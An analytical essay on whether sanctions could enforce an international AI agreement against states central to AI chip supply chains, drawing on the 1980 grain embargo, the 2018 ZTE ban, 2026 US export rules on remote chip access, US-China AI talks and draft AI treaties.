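# Sanctioning a state at the center of AI supply chains

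## AI supply chains, the states at their center, and what sanctions on them would mean

Economic sanctions are disruptions of trade, finance or technology supply that one state or coalition (the sender) threatens or imposes to change or punish the conduct of another (the target). Governments have used them against nuclear programs, invasions and coups, and they are an obvious candidate for enforcing any future international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Most countries buy their AI chips abroad, so sanctions could cut off their supply. Sanctions would be much harder to use against China, the United States or Taiwan, because the senders would be cutting trade with a country whose goods their own AI industries depend on. Some analysts think threats to do so are not credible. Others think control of scarce inputs makes them credible, or that only narrow penalties matched to the violation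 are credible.

The major powers have no binding AI agreement, so no state has ever faced sanctions for breaking one. Evidence on whether the threat of sanctions would work has to come by analogy from disputes over trade, energy and nuclear weapons. But the AI supply chain already exists, and much of the argument depends on who holds which part of it.

### From refined minerals to the data center

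Silicon for AI chips comes from several countries, and governments worry more about metals that the industry uses in small amounts. These are gallium and germanium, which go into power electronics and optical parts, and the rare earths, seventeen metallic elements used in magnets, optics and electronics. China's position is stronger in refining these metals than in mining them. The US Geological Survey, in *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2025*, put China's share of the world's primary gallium production at about 99 percent. The International Energy Agency, in *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2025*, put its share of refining for the rare earths used in magnets at about 91 percent.

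The next stage is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, which has a very short wavelength, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds machines that use it. ASML gets its light sources from a subsidiary in California and its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. The American parts give the US government some control over what ASML can sell.

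American companies do most chip design. Nvidia designs the processors that most AI developers use, while Google and Amazon design their own. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI Chip Sales* (2026) that Nvidia's chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. None of these three companies owns a factory that could make its processors. They send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, those that need the most advanced manufacturing process in volume production. The market research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking revenue at about 70 percent in mid-2025. That figure understates TSMC's share of AI chip production because it also counts older chips for cars and appliances.

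A processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory does this by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung shipped about 79 percent of it in the second quarter of 2025, and the American company Micron shipped the rest, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research. Packaging then joins the memory and processor on a single base, so data travels only millimeters between them. TSMC also does most of this packaging, and a shortage of packaging lines has at times limited Nvidia's output.

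The finished chips go into data centers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. The dataset covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so the split is rough.

| Stage | Dominant state | Share | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
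| Refined gallium | China | about 99% | Primary production, 2024 (US Geological Survey) |
| Refined magnet rare earths | China | about 91% | Refining, 2024 (International Energy Agency) |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | Netherlands | 100% | ASML is the only maker |
| AI chip design | United States | over 60% | Computing capacity from Nvidia chips alone (Epoch AI) |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan | about 70% | TSMC's contract chipmaking revenue, mid-2025 (TrendForce) |
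| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | about 79% | Shipments, second quarter of 2025 (Counterpoint Research) |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | no agreed count | TSMC is the largest supplier |
| AI data centers | United States | about 75% | Computing power in a partial dataset, 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) |

The table's figures can't be used to rank states by power, because they measure different things (tonnage, revenue, computing capacity) and count a company under its home country even where it has plants elsewhere. More importantly, market share doesn't measure how long the rest of the world would take to replace a supplier. Gallium would probably be easier to replace than extreme ultraviolet machines, because it is a by-product of aluminum refining that other countries have produced before, while only ASML has ever sold the machines.

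It is useful to distinguish central from peripheral states by how long others would need to replace what they provide. A central state supplies or hosts something that AI development needs and that others cannot replace within a few years. A peripheral state has no such input and depends on central states for chips, computing power or materials. A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that one state can interrupt it.

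Malaysia hosts a good deal of AI computing, but it is still peripheral by the definition used here. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips from the early 2020s, as the United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this happened because Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips but, it appeared, could lawfully rent time on them in a neighboring country. However, the chips in Malaysia's data centers are subject to American export law, and a customer who loses access to a data center in Johor can look for one in another country.

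No state is central at every stage of the supply chain. The United States designs the chips and hosts the largest share of them, but depends on Taiwan to make them and on China for refined metals. Taiwan, in turn, needs Dutch machines to make the chips. China dominates the first stage but is weak at several later ones. Huawei designs AI chips and Chinese factories make them, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is not a neutral judge, says China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind", as quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. These dependencies mean that almost any state that wanted to punish another at one stage would be exposed to it at a different stage.

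These positions also change with policy. At a press briefing on November 20, 2026, President Trump said that his government would not let American companies build data centers abroad, according to the NPR report *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026). If he follows through, the American share of hosting will presumably grow, and the peripheral states will host less.

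### What a breach might look like

An AI agreement could require its members to declare large training runs (the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns from data), register their stocks of AI chips, and admit inspectors. A member could breach each duty in a different way, and states imposing sanctions could prove some of these breaches much more easily than others.

An undeclared training run is probably the most serious of these violations and the hardest to prove. Nothing crosses a border, so outsiders would have to infer the run from electricity use, chip purchases, an insider's account or the resulting model's abilities. Rented computing adds to the difficulty. If a Chinese company trained a forbidden model on American chips in a Malaysian data center, it would not be obvious whether China, Malaysia or only the company had broken the agreement.

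Hidden chips are easier to detect, at least where the target imported them, because a sender can compare sales records with the declared stock. Chips that a state makes at home leave no export record. A state central to fabrication could therefore hide chips far more easily than a peripheral one, which is a problem for any agreement that relies on counting them.

A refused inspection is the easiest breach to establish. It happens on a known day in front of witnesses, so a coalition of senders would easily agree that it had happened. But they would have to choose a penalty without knowing whether the state was hiding a training run or protecting military or commercial secrets.

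### The penalties that senders could choose from

The most direct sanction is to withhold chips or the machines that make them. The United States already does this to China with export controls, rules that forbid the sale of listed technology or require a license for it. According to TechRadar, the H200 is the best Nvidia processor that Chinese buyers can get under license. Bessent says few of them are ordering it while China builds up its own chip industry. Trump made the skeptics' case against such controls at his November briefing, saying that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves."

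China can restrict exports too. NDTV reported during the Shenzhen summit of November 2026 that China's suspension of its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States would expire later that month, and that its Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures against new American chip rules. Such retaliation is called a counter-sanction, and the trade truce between the two countries exists largely to prevent it.

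Import bans and tariffs block or tax the target's goods, which need not be related to AI. American lawmakers were close to a deal on banning Chinese cars in November 2026, according to NDTV, for reasons unrelated to any AI agreement, and a sender could use the same tool as a penalty. An advantage of tariffs is that a government can set them at any level. It can also withhold a reduction it has promised. In September, the United States and China agreed on lower tariffs for $30 billion of each other's goods, but the first accounts of the Shenzhen talks gave no starting date. Financial measures, such as freezing a target's assets or barring its banks from dollar payments, are mainly an American tool because of the dollar's place in world trade.

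A cloud cut-off stops the target from renting computing power. Until recently this was the least tested item on the list, but there is now a detailed example. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to close off access through data centers in third countries. Exporters need a license to send the chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it gives, or will give, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

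The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of the numbers it handles. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is a small number compared with the clusters that train leading models. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between buildings. The license requirement also covers chips already in a foreign data center if the owner starts renting them to a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

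Two other provisions matter for sanctions on states rather than companies. The rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods. Washington is in effect threatening peripheral states over what data centers on their soil do.

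The rule's legal and political support is uncertain. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that the bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing power, and that it had lobbied Congress for authority over remote access. A foreign data center that loses its license might well cite this history in court. WilmerHale also reads the unusual announcement, which credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, as a sign of disagreement inside the government. KJZZ describes the same split, reporting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favored selling chips to China while Bessent has been more hawkish. A target that sees this split has some reason to wait and see whether the government follows through on a threat.

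The November rule is meant for competing with China, and it applies regardless of how China behaves on AI safety. This limits its use as a penalty, because a threat must be conditional to change a state's conduct, and a restriction already in force gives the target nothing further to lose by cheating. The sanctioning state can then offer to lift the restriction in return for compliance, or look for something it has not yet cut off. After several years of export controls, the United States has fewer such things left to withhold from China.

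### Where US–China AI diplomacy stands

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19. In preparation for the Washington meeting, negotiators held talks on AI alongside their trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

The September summit produced the only written commitments so far. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue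 amid AI tensions* (2026). Both governments confirmed the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which found no major breakthrough in the summit overall. The American account, as summarized in Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*, also mentions continuing work on rare earth shortages, so the United States was asking China for minerals in the same talks that set up the AI dialogue.

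On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, Trump had still been reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing the American lead.

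Trump had changed his tone by the time he was in Shenzhen. "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails," he told reporters on November 20, and KJZZ noted that he gave no details of their content, timing or how they would apply. The narrower phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview with NBC. In HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, a report based on Reuters, Trump says guardrails on at least a minimal basis are a good thing. Asked what "minimal" means, he says he and Xi had not gone into definitions.

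The Chinese record contains even less about the guardrails. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official readout of the meeting, Xi calls for more communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, but the word "guardrails" does not appear. It seems safest to treat the guardrails as an intention that one of the two presidents has announced.

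Bessent also told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. That would be a real restraint on conduct, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Nothing the two governments have agreed so far is known to carry penalties. Most of it would be hard to violate, since a dialogue commits its members only to talk. The incident channel comes closest to a duty that a state could breach, by not reporting a serious accident, but the Chinese text does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Draft AI treaties from outside government go much further, but at the Shenzhen summit Trump declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA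 reports. He and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce comes up for renewal on January 10.

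## The view that threats against a central state are not credible

Suppose a later agreement between the United States and China carried penalties, and one country then refused an inspection. The other would have to decide whether to cut off trade that its own industries need. A threat is credible if the state making it would still find it worth carrying out after the target had defied it. Skeptics think few threats against a central state meet that standard. The target can estimate the threatening state's losses about as well as that state can. If those losses look too large, the target will continue the violation and wait for the other side to back down.

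Skeptics also argue that a target may fully believe a threat and still refuse to give in. This argument comes largely from the political scientist Daniel Drezner. It is in some tension with the claim that the threats are not credible, because Drezner thinks rivals are quite willing to impose sanctions that hurt themselves.

### Drezner's model

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) begins with two cases which suggest that more damaging sanctions are not necessarily more effective. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, UN sanctions supported by nearly the whole world cost it about half of its prewar national product. Saddam Hussein also faced the prospect of war, yet he gave up no territory until a military coalition drove his army out. In 1991 the United States, though friendly to Israel, delayed and then refused it $10 billion in loan guarantees in order to stop settlement building in the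 occupied territories. The Israeli government that resisted lost the next election, and its successor agreed to freeze new settlements.

Drezner explains the difference with a simple game. The sender makes a demand and threatens to disrupt trade, and the target either concedes or refuses. If the target refuses, the sender either backs down or imposes the sanctions, which leads to a deadlock in which both lose trade. *A model of economic coercion* (1999), the book chapter that sets out the game, assumes that governments act as rational, unified actors. It also assumes that states that expect frequent disputes care more about their reputation and about which side gains more from a settlement.

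Each government's choice then depends on its costs of deadlock (what it would lose while the sanctions lasted) and its conflict expectations (how many future disputes it foresees with the other). A sender that expects many disputes doesn't want to be caught bluffing in this one, so it will accept sanctions that hurt its own economy. But the target expects those disputes too, and it is reluctant to concede because a concession would give its rival something to use in the next dispute and show that pressure works. These worries matter much less between allies. An ally will threaten sanctions only if they would do little harm to itself and a lot to the target. The target of such a threat will consider mainly its immediate losses, and will often give way.

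Drezner's predictions also depend on the gap in costs, meaning how much more the target would lose from deadlock than the sender.

| | Few future disputes expected | Many future disputes expected |
|---|---|---|
| Target would lose far more | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Target would lose only a little more | No threat | Minor concessions |

The paradox is that senders readily sanction their adversaries and win little from them, while allies, whom they hesitate to threaten, concede more. A broad break in trade between the United States and China would probably belong in the bottom right cell, since both countries expect many disputes and would lose heavily. Drezner predicts costly sanctions and minor concessions in that case. American pressure on Taiwan or the Netherlands belongs in the left column, where Washington would probably make no threat unless it found a measure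 that cost it little. The model only partly supports the skeptics, because it predicts that an adversary with far more to lose than the sender will concede something.

In *Plausibility probes*, Drezner compared these predictions with earlier statistical work and well-known cases, including the 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline, and thought they had "qualified support". In *Statistical tests*, he tested them on a database of 116 sanctions cases that the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott had compiled. His related article *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) reports strong statistical support for the same hypotheses. Drezner then examined 39 attempts by Russia to coerce the fourteen other post-Soviet states during their first five years of independence.

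The Russian cases are a good test of whether rivals concede less than friends, because the sender is always Russia. But most of the targets depended on Russia for energy or trade, and few could do much damage in return, so the cases are a poor guide to central states. A target that can impose counter-sanctions raises the sender's costs of deadlock, which narrows the gap between the sender's costs and its own. In Drezner's table, a narrower gap leads to even smaller concessions.

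Later data support only part of the theory. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) uses records of threats and sanctions from 1945 to 2005. States with similar alliances threatened each other less often, as Drezner predicts. But sanctions, once imposed, succeeded less often between such states, the reverse of what he predicts. The study also found no clear sign that the friendliest targets had already conceded when threatened, which might have explained this result. Alliances were only a control variable in the study, so these findings hardly refute Drezner, but they make his claim about allies less secure than his own tests suggest.

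### A worked example

A simplified example shows how the two skeptical arguments fit together. The numbers are illustrative, and the rules are not Drezner's own equations. A sender that carries out a sanction loses c and gains r in reputation, so its threat is credible only if r is greater than c. The target yields only if the harm it expects is greater than the value of the violation plus what it would lose by being seen to yield.

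Suppose r is 40. A broad embargo that costs the sender 60 is not credible, because imposing it would leave the sender 20 worse off. A narrow measure that costs the sender 10 is credible, but it harms the target by only 25. The violation is worth 50 to the target, so the target would keep violating the agreement even if yielding did not harm its reputation.

Suppose that the broad embargo would harm the target by 100, and that being seen to yield would harm it by 20, bringing the total harm from yielding to 70. A target that was sure the embargo was coming would give in, since yielding would harm it less. If it thought the sender might be bluffing, it would give in only if it put the chance of an embargo above 70 percent. The embargo is therefore strong enough to work as a threat, but the target has good reason to think the sender will never impose it.

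Rivalry makes the threat more believable but not more useful. If the two states expect many future disputes, r might rise to 70, and the sender would then go through with an embargo even though it would lose 60. But for the same reason, yielding might harm the target by 60 instead of 20. The target would then hold out against any sanction that harmed it by less than 110, including this embargo, and the result would be Drezner's deadlock.

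The skeptics' conclusion depends on which penalties are available. If the sender can also impose one that harms itself by 30 and the target by 90, then under the original numbers the threat is credible and the target yields. People who think that control of scarce inputs gives a state leverage believe such penalties exist.

### The grain embargo of 1980–81

The United States once carried out a costly sanction against a rival that depended on it for an important good. On January 4, 1980, President Carter suspended most grain sales to the Soviet Union in response to its invasion of Afghanistan. The timing looked good because the 1979 Soviet harvest had been very poor and the United States had just offered to sell Moscow 25 million tons over the year to September 1980. A 1975 agreement guaranteed 8 million of those tons, so Carter let them through and withheld the other 17 million.

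American officials met the other big exporters eight days later. None would cut its sales, though they said they would not replace the American grain. That promise had little effect, according to a declassified CIA assessment, *USSR: Adjusting to the US Grain Embargo* (1981). Argentina refused to cooperate and sold the Soviets 6 million tons, where the agency had expected 3 million. The others agreed only to stay at traditional levels, then sold at least as much as in any earlier year. Canada and Australia together sold 8.7 million tons instead of the expected 5.4 million.

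The Soviets replaced about half of the missing grain. Their imports for the year came to about 28 million tons instead of 36 million. They also drew down their stocks, so the grain they fed to livestock fell by only about 2 percent and meat production by 3 percent. The CIA had expected meat production to hold steady without the embargo.

Some critics of the embargo put the replacement much higher, at about 15 million of the 17 million tons. The Christian Science Monitor's *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians* disputed the conclusion they drew from that figure, partly because most of the replacement grain was wheat, while the Soviets mainly wanted corn for their animals. The Soviets also paid premium prices, and the smaller ships that carried Argentine grain congested Soviet ports. The embargo did hurt, but a 3 percent drop in meat production was never likely to make the Soviets withdraw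 from Afghanistan.

The pressure was not going to grow either. The CIA expected Soviet imports to rise to about 34 million tons in the second year even if the embargo continued, with port capacity as the main limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo* argued that Soviet citizens would feel the effects in 1981 if Washington tightened its controls and seriously sought help from other suppliers. That help was already declining, partly because of Washington's actions. Washington had promised not to increase sales to the other exporters' traditional customers, but then signed a grain agreement with China, which Canada and Australia regarded as a breach.

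Even a firmer coalition might not have been enough. Drezner notes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* that repeated statistical tests find either no link or a negative link between international cooperation and the success of sanctions.

In the United States, the cost of the embargo fell on farmers, and the government tried to offset it. According to Agri-Pulse's *Trump tariff war fallout recalls Soviet grain embargo aftermath*, the Department of Agriculture spent about $2.2 billion on compensation. It raised price supports, bought grain from farmers and took over contracts that exporters could no longer fulfill. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, noted that the government had never before tried to offset the effect of such a suspension on agriculture. One economist Agri-Pulse interviewed thinks the compensation probably left farmers better off in the medium term.

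Farmers were not persuaded. Ronald Reagan, who was running for president as a fierce anti-Communist, sided with them and got the Republican platform to include a promise to end the embargo. *Trade Pressure On the Russians*, a newspaper commentary from the campaign, concluded that he valued the farm vote more than ideological purity. He lifted the embargo on April 24, 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. Time's *Bowing to domestic pressure, Reagan ends the grain embargo* quotes him calling it an "ineffective national policy" that had unfairly singled out farmers. Within months the two governments had agreed on up to 6 million tons of extra grain sales, as Time's *A grain deal with the Soviets may benefit both sides* reported.

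The embargo may have harmed American farmers more after it ended than while it was in force. The news organization FERN, summarizing an analysis in farmdoc daily (2018), reports that American corn and wheat exports never really regained their earlier tonnage, and that the American share of the world market shrank over the next four decades. A decline that long must have had other causes as well, but a country that cuts off a customer gives it a reason to find new suppliers and stay with them.

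The repeal is the most useful part of this history for skeptics. Carter's embargo was credible in that he imposed it, at some cost, in an election year, but he could not commit his successor to it. A target that expects the sender's voters to tire first can wait, and in this case the wait was only sixteen months.

The comparison with the grain embargo is weaker on supply. Many countries grow grain, so the Soviets could buy it from Argentina instead. Drezner cites trade theory holding that sanctioning states need more than half the supply of an easily replaced good before they can influence its terms of trade. A state that lost access to TSMC's factories or ASML's machines would have no comparable supplier to turn to, so the embargo's failure is better evidence about domestic politics than about chokepoints.

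### Threats that never became sanctions

Cases like the grain embargo may mislead because they are so visible. Drezner (2003) argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that researchers had been counting the failures and missing many of the successes. Sanctions cost both sides money, so a target that would rather concede than endure them should concede as soon as it faces a believable threat. Governments therefore end up imposing sanctions mostly on targets that have decided to hold out. Only five of the 116 cases in the Hufbauer database ended at the threat stage.

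To find the missing cases, Drezner looked at 195 American disputes over trade, labor standards and environmental rules, where officials have to make threats through a formal process that leaves a record. Targets made significant concessions in 66.7 percent of the cases where the United States threatened sanctions but never imposed them, and in 41.7 percent of the cases where it did impose them. The difference was largest for labor standards, though the United States imposed sanctions in only seven of those cases. It was smallest in trade disputes (56 percent against 33 percent), where the difference narrowly missed even a lenient test of statistical significance.

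The pattern is much weaker in the larger dataset that Morgan and Kobayashi used. They analyzed 625 threats, and the target gave in to 134 of them before sanctions began. Senders dropped another 206 threats and carried out 285, of which 93 succeeded. By Drezner's method of counting, 39 percent of the threats that never became sanctions succeeded, compared with 33 percent of those that did. Threats over security matters, such as military action or arms supplies, were less successful than others in their main analysis. The figures also bear on credibility, because senders imposed sanctions after only 58 percent of the threats that had failed.

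The selection argument is weaker for threats between adversaries. Drezner himself expects that when two states foresee many disputes and the demand leaves no room for compromise, the sender will impose sanctions and the two will reach a deadlock. Threats that succeed without sanctions should therefore occur mostly between friendlier states, or over demands that the two sides can split. Inspection rights might be such a demand, since governments can bargain over the number of sites and the length of notice.

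Drezner does offer some security cases. In 1990 the first Bush administration made approval of a trade agreement with the Soviet Union depend on Mikhail Gorbachev's promise not to intervene militarily in Lithuania. But Gorbachev was trying to end the Cold War and presumably expected fewer disputes with Washington, so this is an odd model for the United States and China today. The standard record of Russian coercion lists five cases with a 40 percent success rate. Drezner included threats and found 39 cases with a 59 percent success rate, but the targets were again Russia's weaker neighbors.

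A more promising kind of hidden success is deterring a violation before it happens. Drezner notes in a footnote that some governments may hold back because they anticipate sanctions, and that some senders may keep quiet because they anticipate failure. Nobody can count either group. But an AI agreement could state its penalties in advance, and a government that quietly decided against a secret training run would not visibly yield. In the example above, a rival would then weigh the embargo's harm of 100 against only the violation's value of 50, because the humiliation of backing down, valued at 60, would not apply. If it also believed that the sender would act, it would comply. If it had already started the run and the sender publicly demanded that it stop, the humiliation would apply again, and deadlock would again be likely.

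## The view that control of scarce inputs makes sanctions credible

People who hold the leverage view think the AI supply chain allows penalties that would hurt the target far more than the sender. A government that controls a chokepoint can withhold one product that the target needs and cannot buy elsewhere, without breaking off trade in general. If doing so harms the sender little, the target has no good reason to expect the sender to back down.

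*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes this case for AI chips by comparing them with nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. AI chips also go out of date so fast that a stockpile protects a target only briefly. And they make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips, so a ban could spare phones and laptops. But that figure is a share of chips, not of sales, and an AI processor sells for far more than a phone chip, so the sender would lose more than 1 percent suggests.

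### Unequal dependence and network hubs

The economist Albert Hirschman explained where such power comes from in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which drew on Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbors. Any government can stop trading with another, so the threat to do so gives it influence only when the interruption would hurt the other side more. The harm to each side depends on what it gains from the trade and on how long and painful it would be to find other partners. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, and Bulgaria for only one or two percent of Germany's, so Bulgaria had to care what the German government wanted.

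Hirschman compared pairs of countries, while the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked at whole networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Farrell and Newman argue that a state also needs domestic institutions able to give such orders, which is why some states with important hubs cannot use them.

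In chip design, the United States has both the hub, Nvidia, and the institution, BIS. Design software may be an even tighter chokepoint. Engineers cannot lay out billions of transistors by hand, and most of them use programs from Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, or Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but began as an American company. Since 2020 Washington has also claimed authority over chips that foreign factories make for Huawei using American software or machines, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that year. A software cut-off would probably harm a target's next chips more than its current ones, because software it has already installed may keep working for a while.

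Even tight control of an input is of little use for a new threat if the state already withholds that input. The Netherlands, for example, has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China, so it cannot threaten to cut off those sales. It could still threaten to withhold older machines, or the spare parts and servicing that keep installed ones running.

Monitoring chips could matter as much as cutting off their supply, because hidden chips and secret training runs are hard to prove. Belfield proposes a registry that would track each advanced chip from factory to data center, starting with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Chips could later confirm their location by responding to a coded signal, since a chip smuggled to China would take slightly longer to respond than one in Europe. Neither the registry nor the location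 checks would reveal chips made in China.

Hirschman's test complicates the leverage view because it applies to everything two countries sell each other. American control of chip design therefore gives Washington influence over Beijing only to the extent that Beijing cannot do comparable harm in return, for example by withholding refined metals.

### ZTE, 2018

The United States came close to destroying a large Chinese company in 2018 by cutting off its American supplies. ZTE, a maker of telecommunications equipment, had pleaded guilty a year earlier to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. Its settlement included penalties of up to $1.19 billion and a suspended seven-year ban on receiving American goods and technology. In April 2018 BIS concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved and activated the ban through a denial order. ZTE relied on American processors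 and optical parts, and on Google's software for its phones. On May 9, just over three weeks after the order, it announced that its main operations had stopped.

Four days later, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost," he explained. The two governments were in trade talks at the time. In June the Commerce Department agreed to lift the ban if ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted compliance monitors chosen by BIS for ten years. The settlement also included a ten-year ban, suspended unless ZTE committed further violations. BIS lifted the denial order in July.

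The Senate had voted to restore the ban, but Kilcrease (2026), in *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, describes the final law as a limited ban that only stopped the US government from buying ZTE and Huawei products. She also thinks Washington's mixed signals about its aims make the wider campaign against the two companies hard to judge. Some measures were meant to protect American networks, some punished sanctions violations, and some looked like an attempt to put Huawei out of business.

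The case is strong evidence for the leverage view. The ban shut down a multinational company in weeks, and most of the American losses fell on a few suppliers. The ban also resembled treaty enforcement more than most sanctions do, because ZTE had accepted specific duties and a penalty for breaching them, and it incurred that penalty when it did.

But the ban on ZTE didn't last, and China didn't have to retaliate to end it. Xi asked for help, and Trump treated the punishment of a lawbreaker as something he could offer in a trade negotiation. ZTE had to pay heavily to get the ban lifted. Still, the more a penalty hurts, the more the target will offer to end it, and that offer may have nothing to do with the violation. If the United States cut off chips over a secret training run, China could offer to buy more American soybeans, and a president might accept.

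ZTE was also a company, and the demands on it concerned its own management. Beijing did not have to give up a military program or admit inspectors. The case is strong evidence that losing American technology can cripple a firm, but much weaker evidence that threatening a major power with the same loss would make it yield.

### Draft agreements that rely on withholding chips

Several proposed AI agreements would turn this kind of power into a standing penalty. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that have not accepted international safeguards. An international AI agency would set safety standards and check whether states met them. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant, and could resume sales once that state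 complied. One purpose is to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers by leaving them unregulated.

Belfield assumes that the states controlling the supply chain are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and that they will stay on the same side. China would probably be outside the agency. The proposal has no procedure for a violation by one of the chip-making states. Taken literally, its rule would require Taiwan to stop shipping Nvidia's processors to American customers if the agency found the United States noncompliant. It is hard to imagine Taiwan doing this, because it depends on the United States for weapons.

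China has a much larger role in the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used, and require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement.

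This treaty would normally allow AI chip sales between members and prohibit sales to outsiders. Each transfer of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the Council's unanimous approval, because a state might otherwise join, build factories and then withdraw. The two strongest AI powers would thus use their combined control of the supply chain against everyone else.

The draft treaty has a procedure for handling a violation by the United States or China, but it is weak. The Council can demand that a violator surrender its chips and can call for sanctions, but it decides by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member accused of cheating. Either country could apparently block a finding against itself, or even a surprise inspection on its own territory.

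If the Council is deadlocked, any member with credible evidence may act alone. The treaty permits "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers, as a last resort. Except in emergencies, a state should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. The skeptics' problem therefore remains, because one major power must still decide whether punishing the other is worth the consequences. Members also promise not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions, but the draft treats sanctions as a step before those actions. Read literally, it protects a state from counter-sanctions if it bombs a data center, but not if it bans the violator's exports.

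Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards against withdrawal but leave them out of the main text. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centers that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. They could also require new chips to get regular approval from several countries to keep running, or put important data centers in third countries. These measures would reduce the need for a costly trade embargo, but they probably remain only options because each government would have to give its main rival a way to disable its AI industry.

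*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with seven other proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Three of the eight include export controls on AI chips, two include controls on chipmaking equipment, and four include kill switches. Koopmanschap and Barten think that because so few plants can produce these chips, states could keep newly made ones under control or, in the worst case, halt production. This assumes that the governments with authority over those plants would cooperate. Their taxonomy doesn't cover how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement, or what should happen after someone detects a violation.

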